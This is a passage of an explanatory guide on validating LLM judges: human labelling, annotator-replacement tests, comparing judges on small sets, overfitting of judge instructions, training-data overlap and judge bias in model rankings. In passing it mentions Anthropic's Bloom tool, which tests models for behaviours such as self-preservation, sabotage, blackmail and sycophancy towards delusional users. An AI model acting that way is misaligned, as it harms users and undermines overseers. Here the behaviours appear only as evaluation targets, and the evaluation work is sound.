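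Using several independent labellers reduces random errors. If three people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. Measured against this majority, the judge with a true accuracy of 95% would appear 92% accurate instead of 86%. A majority vote does not remove errors that the labellers share.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which tests whether judges notice meaningful edits to a sentence, has an unusually careful labelling procedure. The researchers had people label the edits, because a judge could score well against a model's labels by sharing that model's blind spot. Three annotators who knew the subject labelled every pair of sentences, without seeing each other's labels or knowing which sentence was the original. They first practised on shared items, which the researchers discussed with them and then discarded. They could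 also answer "cannot tell". The majority view became the label, and when all three annotators differed, which happened on 2 of 478 pairs, the researchers reported the pair as unlabelled.

They also measured the annotators' agreement as a plain percentage, because kappa can be misleading when one answer is nearly always right. For one type of edit, the annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was only 0.324.

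The team should keep every individual label as well as the majority label. The majority label alone does not show whether the vote was three to none or two to one, and some of the methods below need the individual labels.

### When more than one label is reasonable

Even with clear criteria, some items could reasonably have several labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of forced choice, in which raters must pick one label for such an item. The alternative is a response set, in which raters mark every reasonable label.

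Suppose 30 of the 40 answers in the running example are clear and 10 are ambiguous, like the one about the meeting. On the ambiguous answers, people would accept either label, but when they have to choose, they give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and say "none". Both judges also accept either label, but when they have to choose, Judge A picks "none" and Judge B picks the more cautious label, "invented". On the clear answers, A makes six mistakes and B makes none.

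| | Correct on clear answers | Choice on ambiguous answers | Agreement with forced choices | Agreement if either label counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 24 of 30 | "None" | 34 of 40 (85%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Judge B | 30 of 30 | "Invented" | 30 of 40 (75%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |

A team that relied on the forced choices would select A, the judge that makes real mistakes. More raters would not help, because forced choices don't record why people chose as they did. If 70% choose "none", the other 30% may be certain that the fact is invented, or everyone may think that both labels are reasonable.

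Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. They selected the judge that agreed best with people by various measures, then checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property such as toxicity is. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reports that judges differed widely in how they handled ambiguity. The researchers asked each judge about every item ten times in each format. When a judge had said that a summary was not fluent, the estimated probability that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave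 the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

The human data here are partly simulated. The existing datasets recorded only people's forced choices, so the researchers constructed the human response sets, varying the amount of hidden ambiguity over the range they had found in the judges. The experiments therefore show how badly selection can go wrong if people resolve ambiguity about as inconsistently as language models do, but they do not measure how often that happens.

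The researchers recommend first removing the ambiguity where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option with a clear definition, and collecting response sets where it isn't. A team that already has forced choices can collect both formats for a small part of the set. In the experiments, collecting both for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. If a team can only get forced choices, it should compare the distribution of the judge's answers on each item with that of people's answers, instead of reducing people's answers to a majority label.

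### The Alternative Annotator Test

When people disagree, a judge can't match all of them, so a fixed target such as 90% agreement makes little sense. A more useful standard is whether the judge does as well as another person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test. It is meant for teams that want to replace human labellers with a judge, rather than keep some human labels to correct the judge's scores. For yes-or-no labels it works as follows:

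1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items.
2. The team sets one person aside. For each item, it calculates what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. It counts how often the judge matched the others at least as well as that person did, and how often that person matched them at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
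4. It tests whether the judge's percentage is higher than the person's percentage minus a margin. The margin reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues use 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each person, adjusts for having run several tests, and counts the judge's wins. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

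Suppose Ana is the person set aside, and there are 100 items. The judge matches the others better than Ana does on 12 items, Ana does better on 15, and they tie on 73. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 85% and Ana scores 88%. With a margin of 20 points, a judge that was too weak would have less than a 0.1% chance of doing this well, so the judge counts as beating Ana. With a margin of 10 points, that chance is about 9%, and the judge does not beat her. The choice of margin can therefore decide the result, so the team should fix it before looking at the data.

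Calderon and colleagues tried six language models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with some form of instructions. Results varied even within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on features related to colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. With a margin of 20 points, the best model usually passed with fewer than 100 items, and in half the cases with fewer than 50. A margin of 10 points typically required 100 to 150 items.

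### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test compares the judge with particular people, so the same people have to label the same items. This is often impossible with crowd workers, who may label only a few items each. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a successor in November 2026 that needs at least three labels per item but doesn't need to know who gave them. It works as follows:

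1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the labelled items (at random, with repeats allowed).
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels at random. These form the human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one label per item with the judge's. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the relative of kappa, for both panels.
5. Set the margin at 10% of the human panel's disagreement, which is 1 minus its alpha.
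6. Repeat these steps several hundred times. The judge passes if the mixed panel's alpha plus the margin exceeds the human panel's alpha in at least 95% of the rounds.

On a dataset of news summaries, the human alpha averaged 0.60. The disagreement was therefore 0.40 and the margin 0.04, so the mixed panel needed an alpha above 0.56. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge, the panel's alpha averaged 0.54, which was too low. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it averaged 0.65, so the mixed panel was more consistent than three people were.

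Omar and colleagues ran the test on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with 18 judges. Not every judge could handle every medium, which left 201 pairs of judge and dataset. When told to reason step by step, the judges passed in 71 of these pairs (35%). Taking the best of up to five kinds of instructions for each pair raised this to 95 (47%). The results depended more on the task than on the judge. Every judge passed at identifying opinions in restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets.

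The researchers could check the test itself on one dataset, because its small photographs have known correct labels. People labelled these photographs with an average accuracy of 94%. Nine combinations of judge and instructions were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

About 100 items were often sufficient. In simulations with 100 items, judges that were more accurate than people passed 88% of the time, while less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. With 200 items, the more accurate judges passed 98% of the time. On the real datasets, judges that passed with 300 items needed an average of 115. With three labels per item, 100 items require 300 human labels, compared with 40 in the running example if one person labels each answer.

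### What the two tests assume

Both tests assume that the items represent the cases where the team will use the judge, which rules out a set picked by hand for variety. They also assume that the annotators' shared judgments are worth reproducing. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge which always gives the majority label gets the best possible score on their measure for comparing judges. It would get that score even where the majority was wrong. Omar and colleagues state that their test can't detect errors that a judge shares with the annotators. To find those errors, a team needs labels from a better source, such as experts with more time or records that settle the question.

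The tests behave differently when people hardly agree. In the Alternative Annotator Test, erratic labels make it hard to show that the judge beats anyone, so the judge will probably fail. In AltRA-Test, the margin grows as people's agreement falls, which can make passing too easy. In simulations, a judge that gave random labels never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but began to pass below that. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend AltRA-Test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their datasets fell below that, including some in which people chose the better of two generated images or videos.

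A judge can also pass by following the majority while disagreeing with a smaller group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. The researchers then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three judges failed among Latinx annotators.

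## Can the same small set show which of several judges is best?

Once a team has labelled 40 items, it can easily run several judges on them and keep the one that agrees best with the human labels. This works well for rejecting poor judges but less well for choosing between the best ones. The chosen judge will also usually do worse on new items than on the ones used to choose it.

### Eleven judges on forty transcripts

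Anthropic compared judges this way for Bloom, its tool for generating behavioural tests. Gupta and colleagues had 11 language models judge their 40 hand-labelled transcripts, which covered 12 behaviours and spanned the range of scores. Anthropic published the correlations when it announced the tool. The table shows six of them, with approximate 95% intervals from the formula for Spearman's correlation.

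| Judge | Correlation with hand labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 | 0.47 to 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | −0.09 to 0.51 |

The intervals assume a random sample, but the team picked the 40 transcripts for variety, so the uncertainty about ordinary transcripts is larger than the intervals show.

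Some differences are still clear. GPT-5's interval lies entirely below Opus 4.1's, and the two weakest judges' scores might be unrelated to the hand labels. Gupta and colleagues concluded that o4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B were less suitable as judges, or would need much more guidance.

It is harder to say whether Opus 4.1 is really better than Sonnet 4.5, because their intervals overlap between 0.72 and 0.87. Opus 4.1 agreed with people more closely at the two ends of the scale than in the middle, but the team published no such breakdown for Sonnet 4.5, so this doesn't help compare them.

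### Comparing two judges on the same items

Two judges can have overlapping intervals even when one is clearly better. Each interval includes the uncertainty from which transcripts happened to be in the set, but both judges scored the same transcripts. A set with many easy transcripts would raise both correlations, and much of that shared effect cancels out when the team subtracts one correlation from the other.

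García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, used simulations to compare ten tests for such differences and found five of them dependable when the data follow a bell curve. The tests also need the correlation between the two judges' own scores, which researchers rarely report. Anthropic did report it, and for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.852. The Williams test, which García-Pérez puts first, is

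t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[(n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / (2R + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³(n − 3)/(n − 1))]

R = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the judges' correlations with people, r̄ is their average and r₁₂ is the correlation between the judges. With 0.856, 0.747 and 0.852 on 40 transcripts, R is 0.073 and t is 2.35. Two equally good judges would differ by at least this much about 2.4% of the time. If each judge had scored its own separate set of 40, the figure would be about 24%.

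The evidence for Opus 4.1 is weaker than 2.4% suggests. The test is designed for Pearson correlations, and allowing for the greater variability of rank correlations raises the figure to around 5%. The test also assumes that the team had planned to compare these two judges, but the team tried 11 judges, which make 55 possible pairs, and identified the leader after seeing the results. The 40 transcripts suggest, but don't establish, that Opus 4.1 is the better judge.

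With the raw scores, a team could use a randomisation test, which doesn't assume a bell curve. The team would convert each judge's scores to ranks, swap the two judges' ranks on a random selection of transcripts and recalculate the gap between their correlations. They would repeat this several thousand times and count how often the swapped data gave a gap as large as the real one. If the judges were interchangeable, swapping their ranks would make no difference on average, so the real gap would be typical of the gaps in the swapped data.

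García-Pérez also warns against the common shortcut of testing each correlation against zero and comparing the results. With 120 observations, a correlation of 0.180 passes this test and one of 0.179 fails it, although the two are practically identical. In the table above, GPT-5's interval excludes zero and o4-mini's includes it, but this does not show GPT-5 is the better judge.

When two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on the same items, only the items where one is right and the other wrong help show which is better. Suppose Judge A agrees with people on 36 of 40 items and Judge B on 32. The evidence for A is strongest if A is right on every item that B gets right, plus four more. But if the judges were equally good, chance would still favour the same judge on all four of those items 12.5% of the time, so the ten-point gap is not convincing. With six items, the figure is 3.1%. On a 40-item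 set, a judge therefore has to lead by at least six items, or 15 percentage points, to pass the usual 5% test.

Even very large sets may not separate good metrics. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, compared metrics that score how well a caption describes an image. For each test set, they tested all 28 pairs of the eight best metrics on the same captions, correcting for the number of comparisons. On two sets, with about 15,000 and 26,000 human ratings, the tests separated fewer than half the pairs. On a third, with about 3,300 captions, they separated almost none.

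### Three transcripts per behaviour

Bloom's 40 transcripts show that Opus 4.1's scores broadly follow human scores across a mixture of behaviours, but three or four transcripts per behaviour show very little about how well it scores any single behaviour. A judge that scored three transcripts at random, without ties, would rank them in the same order as people one time in six.

A judge can have a high overall correlation even if it fails completely within each behaviour. In this invented example, the judge correctly rates the more serious behaviours as worse on average, but reverses the order of the transcripts within each one.

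| Behaviour | People's scores | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Sabotage | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Blackmail | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

Spearman's correlation is 0.80 over all nine transcripts but −1 within each behaviour. Nothing suggests that Opus 4.1 behaves like this, but a single correlation over all the transcripts can't rule out milder versions of the problem.

This matters for Bloom because its benchmarks report a separate rate for each of four behaviours, including self-preservation and sycophancy towards delusional users. To check the judge on each behaviour as thoroughly as on the mixture, the team would need about 40 transcripts for each, or 160 in all.

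### The best of eleven

Suppose 11 judges each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. On 40 items, each will get about 32 right, but scores will vary by chance. On average, the best judge will get almost 36 right, or about 90%, and the worst will score about 70%. A team that picks the top scorer and reports its score will overstate that judge's accuracy by about ten points. With 100 items, the best score would be about 86% on average, and with 400, about 83%.

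Trying many judges therefore weakens the evidence for the one that wins. In the running example, the judge got 36 of 40 right. A judge with a true accuracy of 75% would reach 36 only 1.6% of the time, but if the team had tried 11 judges with that accuracy, at least one would have reached 36 about 16% of the time, so the team could no longer rule out a true accuracy of 75% for the winner.

These figures are upper estimates because real judges share some errors. For instance, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers that match their own. Shared errors raise or lower all the scores together, so they don't make any one judge stand out. If the errors of every pair of judges had a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 11 would appear about 87% accurate instead of 90%.

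When judges really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. On 40 items, luck gives the score of an 80%-accurate judge a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the real share of the winner's lead over the average judge is about

5² / (5² + 6.3²) = 39%.

A judge that scores 90% when the average is 80% would then score about 84% on new items. In Bloom's comparison, the judges' correlations range from 0.23 to 0.86. Luck alone would produce a far narrower range, which means much of Opus 4.1's lead over the weaker judges must be real. Its 0.86 is still probably a little too high, because it is the best of 11 results.

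A team can also combine all the judges instead of choosing one. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) used labelled items to learn how to turn the verdicts of every available judge into a probability. In nearly every comparison, this did better than keeping only the judges with the highest accuracy on the labelled items. Choosing the top five with perfect knowledge of their accuracy still did worse than using them all. However, every judge has to score every item, and 40 labels may be too few to learn how to combine 11 judges.

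### Tuning the instructions on the test items

Rewriting a single judge's instructions can inflate its score in the same way. Suppose the judge in the running example disagrees with people on four answers. The team reads those answers, adds a sentence to the instructions for each one and runs the judge again. The judge now agrees with people on all 40. Some of the new sentences may help with other answers, but others may only describe a quirk of one answer, and the perfect score can't show which.

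Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect with language models that rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of items. They also scored the results on 600 items held out from this selection.

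| Items used to choose instructions | Final score above held-out accuracy, after subtracting the starting difference |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13.6 points |
| 64 | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 1.7 points |

A set of 40 items falls between the first two rows. These instructions were for answering questions, but a team makes the same kind of selection when it keeps whichever judge instructions score best.

The apparent progress can be entirely false. On the bank queries, with 16 items, the score used for selection rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. After the first rewrite, most of the new versions made the instructions worse. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but these did not give better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, although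 a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, checked for the problem in real judges. They were studying whether language models describe data faithfully when the data contradict what the models have learned. They labelled 540 texts for tuning the judge's instructions and another 108 for testing. They tuned the instructions with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, then ran five judges with the final instructions. The table gives a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

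| Judge | 540 tuning items | 108 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Only DeepSeek, the judge used for tuning, got much worse on the held-out texts, which the researchers interpret as a sign of overfitting. It gave exactly the same score as people on 54.8% of the tuning texts and 48.1% of the 108 held-out texts. Chance may explain part of this drop, since the Wilson interval for the held-out figure is 39% to 57%. The researchers had also used DeepSeek's first scores to balance both samples. If the samples therefore included more of its unusual scores than a random sample would, this may have made DeepSeek look worse than the other judges.

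The choice of judge changed the size of the effect the study measured. Kimi K3, which the researchers chose for its combination of agreement and cost, rated texts based on false data 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts based on true data. DeepSeek rated them 0.18 points lower, a difference more than three times as large.

### What Bloom's procedure avoided

Gupta and colleagues labelled their 40 transcripts only after they had finalised the judge's scaffold (the instructions and code around the model), so they could not have adjusted it to fit those labels. This precaution needs no extra labelling and makes the 0.86 much more credible than a score on items used for tuning.

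The comparison between models is less fair. During development, the team read other transcripts and refined the instructions to fix the failures it saw in Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Gupta and colleagues say this is probably part of why those two models came first. Opus 4.1's improvement may carry over to new transcripts, but the team never refined the instructions to fix GPT-5's mistakes. The study therefore compares the models under one set of instructions, and a different set could change their order.

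GPT-5 was also less consistent. When the judges scored each of 50 transcripts five times, GPT-5 often changed its scores, while the Claude models rarely did. Some of GPT-5's lower correlation may therefore come from random variation, which averaging several scores would reduce. Measuring consistency requires no human labels, but a consistent judge can still be wrong every time.

New models quickly make any such comparison out of date. The 11 judges predate Claude Opus 4.5, and the example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a later implementation of the tool, uses Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. A team can easily test a new model on the same 40 labels. But the more models or sets of instructions it tries, the more likely it is that one will score high by luck.

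### Dividing a small set

The usual remedy is to split the labelled items into a development set, used to choose the judge and improve its instructions, and a test set, used once to measure the result. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, a guide for AI developers, recommends about 100 labelled items for each kind of failure, half passes and half fails. Between 10% and 20% of them supply examples for the judge's instructions, and the rest are split equally between development and testing. The team improves the judge until it correctly labels more than 90% of the passes and more than 90% of the fails in the development set, then runs it once on the test set.

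This leaves about 20 passes and 20 fails for the final test. If the judge catches 18 of the 20 fails, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 70% to 97%. The estimate no longer has the bias from tuning, but it is imprecise.

Splitting the set does much more harm when there are only 40 items. An even split of the running example would leave only five answers with an invented fact in each half. Even if the judge caught all five in the test half, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 57% to 100%. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) had only 30 labelled samples, and used 20 to tune its judge and 10 to test it. Agreement on the ten rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a measure where 1 means that the judge and people always give the same mark. Since the possible marks were 0, 0.5 and 1, a gain of 0.06 on ten samples is little more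 than the effect of correcting one mark by 0.5 for each quality scored.

A team with 40 labels should therefore avoid splitting them if it can. It can develop the judge on answers it reads informally, settle the instructions and the choice of model, and only then label the 40, as the Bloom team did with its instructions. If it has already used the 40 to choose between judges or to improve one, it needs new labels to measure the final judge's accuracy.

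### Test items in the training data

Separating development and test items protects a team only if no test item has entered the judge's training some other way. Zhang and colleagues looked for such overlaps in Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three collections of human ratings for image captions. Researchers use them both to train metrics that predict human ratings and to rank the metrics. Each collection has separate training and test parts, but the collections share many images and ratings.

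The researchers compared the images pixel by pixel and the captions word for word. Spica's training set contained 68.4% of the ratings in Polaris's test set, and Nebula's training set contained 50.2%. The human scores for the duplicates were nearly always identical. Training a metric on Spica therefore exposed it to most of the correct answers in Polaris's test set.

To measure the effect, the researchers retrained two metrics with and without the duplicates. Pearl, which learns from Spica, had a Kendall's tau of 0.613 on the Polaris test with the duplicates in its training data and 0.576 without them. Removing data could have weakened Pearl for other reasons, so they also compared the gain on the duplicated items, 0.064, with the gain on images Pearl had never seen, 0.012. The gain on the duplicated items also grew with each pass through the training data, from 0.025 to 0.104, as it would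 if Pearl were memorising them.

Pearl would have ranked above every other metric on the Polaris test with the duplicates included, but it came 12th without them. The duplicates added less than 0.01 to the score of the other metric, DENEB, although its training data contained half of the test. Pearl's training data, Spica, stores a duplicated caption once for each person who rated it, about six times on average, while DENEB's, Nebula, stores it once, so Pearl had more opportunities to memorise each answer. The two metrics also learn differently, so the amount of overlap alone doesn't show how much a score is inflated.

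The problem arises when later studies compare these metrics across collections. Zhang and colleagues do not say the original results were wrong. Each metric was originally tested on sets that hardly overlapped with its own training data.

A judge that works from written instructions can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the team puts a labelled answer into the instructions as an example, that answer can no longer be a test item. Closely related answers can also give the judge an advantage, because advice written for a development answer might also fit a test answer about the same document. If the 40 answers in the running example were about eight documents, the team should keep all the answers about each document in the same part.

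## Does close agreement with people make a metric safe for ranking models?

A judge can agree with people on more than 90% of answers and still score one model well above another that is just as good. Agreement depends on how many errors the judge makes, but a ranking also depends on which models' answers they affect and whether they raise or lower the scores.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. Model A writes long answers and Model B writes short ones. The judge tends to accept long answers, so it accepts 20% of A's wrong answers and rejects only 2% of A's right ones. It accepts 2% of B's wrong answers and rejects 12% of B's right ones.

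| | Model A (long answers) | Model B (short answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 700 |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 686 | 616 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 60 | 6 |
| Score the judge reports | 75% | 62% |
| Share of answers the judge marks correctly | 93% | 91% |

Across both models, the judge is right on 1,836 of 2,000 answers, or about 92%. Its kappa is 0.81, which counts as "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Yet its scores for the two models differ by 12 points, even though the models are equally good. Judging more answers would not help, because it would only make the scores of 75% and 62% more precise.

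Checking the judge's accuracy separately for each model would not reveal the problem either, since the two accuracies, 93% and 91%, are nearly the same. But the judge's errors mostly raise Model A's score (60 of 74 errors) and lower Model B's (84 of 90).

### What a correct ranking requires

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, define judge bias as the score a judge reports for a model minus the model's true score. If b is the share of the model's answers that are right, then

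judge bias = (share of wrong answers accepted) × (1 − b) − (share of right answers rejected) × b.

The judge's bias is 0.20 × 0.30 − 0.02 × 0.70, or +4.6 points, for Model A and 0.02 × 0.30 − 0.12 × 0.70, or −7.8 points, for Model B. The measured gap between the models is the true gap, which is zero here, plus the difference between the two biases, which is 12.4 points.

A judge can make many errors and still rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for every model. Suppose it accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, whichever model wrote them. A model that answers a share b of questions correctly then gets a score of f + b × (1 − f − m), which rises with b as long as f and m add up to less than 1. With both error rates at 10%, models that are right 70% and 80% of the time score 66% and 74%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8 but the order is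 still correct.

To rank models safely, the judge must be equally likely to accept a wrong answer whichever model wrote it, and equally likely to reject a right one.

A judge can violate this condition even if it has no information about which chatbot wrote each answer. Suppose the earlier judge, which catches 95% of obvious inventions and 55% of subtle ones, also flags 10% of clean answers. Two chatbots each invent facts in a quarter of their answers, but 10% of the first chatbot's inventions are subtle, compared with 80% of the second's. The judge flags 30% of the first chatbot's answers and 23% of the second's, so the second looks more truthful only because its inventions are harder to spot.

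Close agreement only loosely limits how far a judge can distort the gap between two models. If a judge agrees with the labels on a share r of every model's answers, it could overstate one model's score by up to 1 − r and understate another's by as much. Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement alone guarantees the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − r). At 92% agreement, that is 16 percentage points. For two models that are two points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each. To establish that, a team would have to check about 300 answers from each model and find no judge errors. These figures are for the worst case, in which every error on one model raises its score and every error on the other lowers it. The judge in the example comes fairly close to that case.

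### When the models are better than the judge

Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can reverse a ranking completely. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and its answers then serve as the answer key. Models C and D both get those 80 questions right, but C gets 5 of the other 20 right and D gets 15. The key is wrong on those 20, so a model matches it only by being wrong too, which happens 15 times for C and 5 times for D. C therefore scores 95 and D scores 85, although C answered 85 questions correctly and D answered 95.

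The researchers showed the effect on real questions using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. They used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, to grade Claude Sonnet and two artificial versions of it, made by correcting enough wrong answers to raise its score by 5 and 10 points. They also had Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, grade the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. Both judges got the order of the models badly wrong.

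All these models are from 2024 or earlier and are outdated, but the proof applies whenever the models being ranked answer correctly every question the judge does, and more. The setting is unfavourable to the judge, though, because marking a multiple-choice answer without a key is as hard as answering the question. A judge that compares an answer with a source document has an easier task, so a reversal is less likely.

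The problem is worst when the system being evaluated contains the judge. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives the example of BM25, a classic method of ranking search results by keywords. If researchers defined the relevant documents as the top 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 would get a perfect score. A search system built with the language model that later judges it can gain in the same way, by matching the judge's decisions.

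### Judges that prefer some models

Researchers have known since the first large studies of LLM judges that the judges' errors depend on features that differ between the models being judged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described a bias towards long answers and a possible bias towards a judge's own answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the length bias varies between model families, so a fix that works for one provider's judge may fail for another's. It also warns that judges' style preferences could penalise models that use less formatting.

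Han and Kim measured such preferences in their Chatbot Arena battles. For each provider, they took the battles in which exactly one of the two systems came from that provider and compared the judge's scores with the users' votes. The table shows how many percentage points more (or less) often each judge favoured the provider's systems than the voters did, with ties counted as half a win.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
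|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10 | +8 | −2 | −16 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7 | +9 | 0 | −15 | −17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10 | +13 | +10 | −7 | −3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +25 | −11 | −7 | −13 | −15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11 | +16 | +13 | −11 | −6 |

All five judges had strong preferences, yet Haiku and Flash-Lite ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, probably because they favoured the same systems. Voters put four Google and OpenAI systems at the top and three Claude models at the bottom, and these two judges exaggerated that order. Luna favoured the Claude models, and its ranking had little in common with the voters'. Haiku and Flash-Lite might do much worse on a set of systems where people preferred the Claude models.

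These results do not show that the judges were wrong and the voters right. Luna also ran with reasoning turned off, which may have made it a worse judge. But more verdicts would probably not have fixed its ranking, because in samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair, its verdicts did not settle on the voters' favourite in 16 of the 23 pairings where the voters had a clear one.

Agreement on single answers is still some guide to how well a judge ranks. In Han and Kim's study, the two judges with the highest kappa also produced the two best rankings, and the one with the lowest kappa produced the worst. Gera and colleagues found a looser connection in a larger study. They tested 48 judges, consisting of ten language models, each asked for a verdict in four ways, and eight reward models (models trained to score answers). Each judge scored the answers of 63 systems to 500 instructions. The best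 ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with Chatbot Arena's, which means the two rankings ordered about one pair of systems in twelve differently. Some of these judges were also compared on RewardBench, a test of accuracy on single answers, and the more accurate judges were not always the better rankers. The way of asking for a verdict mattered nearly as much as the choice of language model.

Some of these judges also exaggerated the gaps between systems, an error that leaves their order intact. Where people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time.

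### False findings at high agreement

For judges that give graded scores, higher agreement with people can make a false finding more likely. Arawjo simulated studies in which two or more groups of answers were equally good but the judge's errors differed between them. A standard significance test should then show a difference in only 5% of studies. On ratings from 1 to 5, the rate of false findings was highest when agreement between the judge and people was about 0.80 to 0.90, and it returned to 5% only above 0.99. The same pattern held for several measures of agreement. When the simulated judge had no bias, the rate stayed at about 5% at every level of agreement.

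Random noise and bias both lower agreement, but they have opposite effects on a significance test. Noise makes differences between groups harder to detect, including false ones. Suppose two models are equally good, people's marks have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds 0.4 to every mark it gives one of the models. A team compares 100 answers from each.

| Noise in the judge's marks (standard deviation) | Correlation with people's marks | Chance of a false finding |
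|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 72% |

The bias is the same in every row. As the noise falls, the judge agrees more closely with people, and the test detects the bias more often. The risk disappears only when agreement is so close to perfect that any remaining bias must be too small to matter.

For yes-or-no verdicts, unlike scores on a scale, a higher Cohen's kappa did mean a lower risk of false findings in Arawjo's simulations. This is probably because a biased verdict is an outright disagreement, whereas a bias of a fraction of a mark barely affects agreement on a scale. But at a kappa of 0.81, the same as in the example with Models A and B, false findings still occurred about 37% of the time. These percentages depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, so they show that false findings can occur but don't estimate how often they do in practice.

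Arawjo also demonstrated the problem with real essays. Trained raters had scored 860 essays on four topics by students in the US who were learning English. The average scores for the four topics ranged only from 3.06 to 3.15 on a five-point scale, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.47). Arawjo then imagined a researcher who could not afford to have all the essays rated and instead averaged the scores of six language models from six providers. The researcher checked these averages against two human raters on 30 random essays per topic and got a kappa of 0.66, or "substantial agreement".

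The researcher then tests the judges' scores for all 860 essays and finds a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). Three of the six pairs of topics also differ significantly. The finding is false because the judges scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high on average and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. Biases this small hardly affect kappa, but with 860 essays they are enough to produce a significant result. Choosing a different 120 essays for the human check would not have exposed the problem, since the median kappa over 300 random choices was 0.63.

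The groups in this demonstration were topics, but they could have been models. A bias can also hide a real difference. Arawjo illustrates this with an invented judge that gives longer feedback higher scores. New instructions improve a chatbot's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also make it shorter. The judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower, even though its agreement with people is 0.83.

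### Counting models as well as answers

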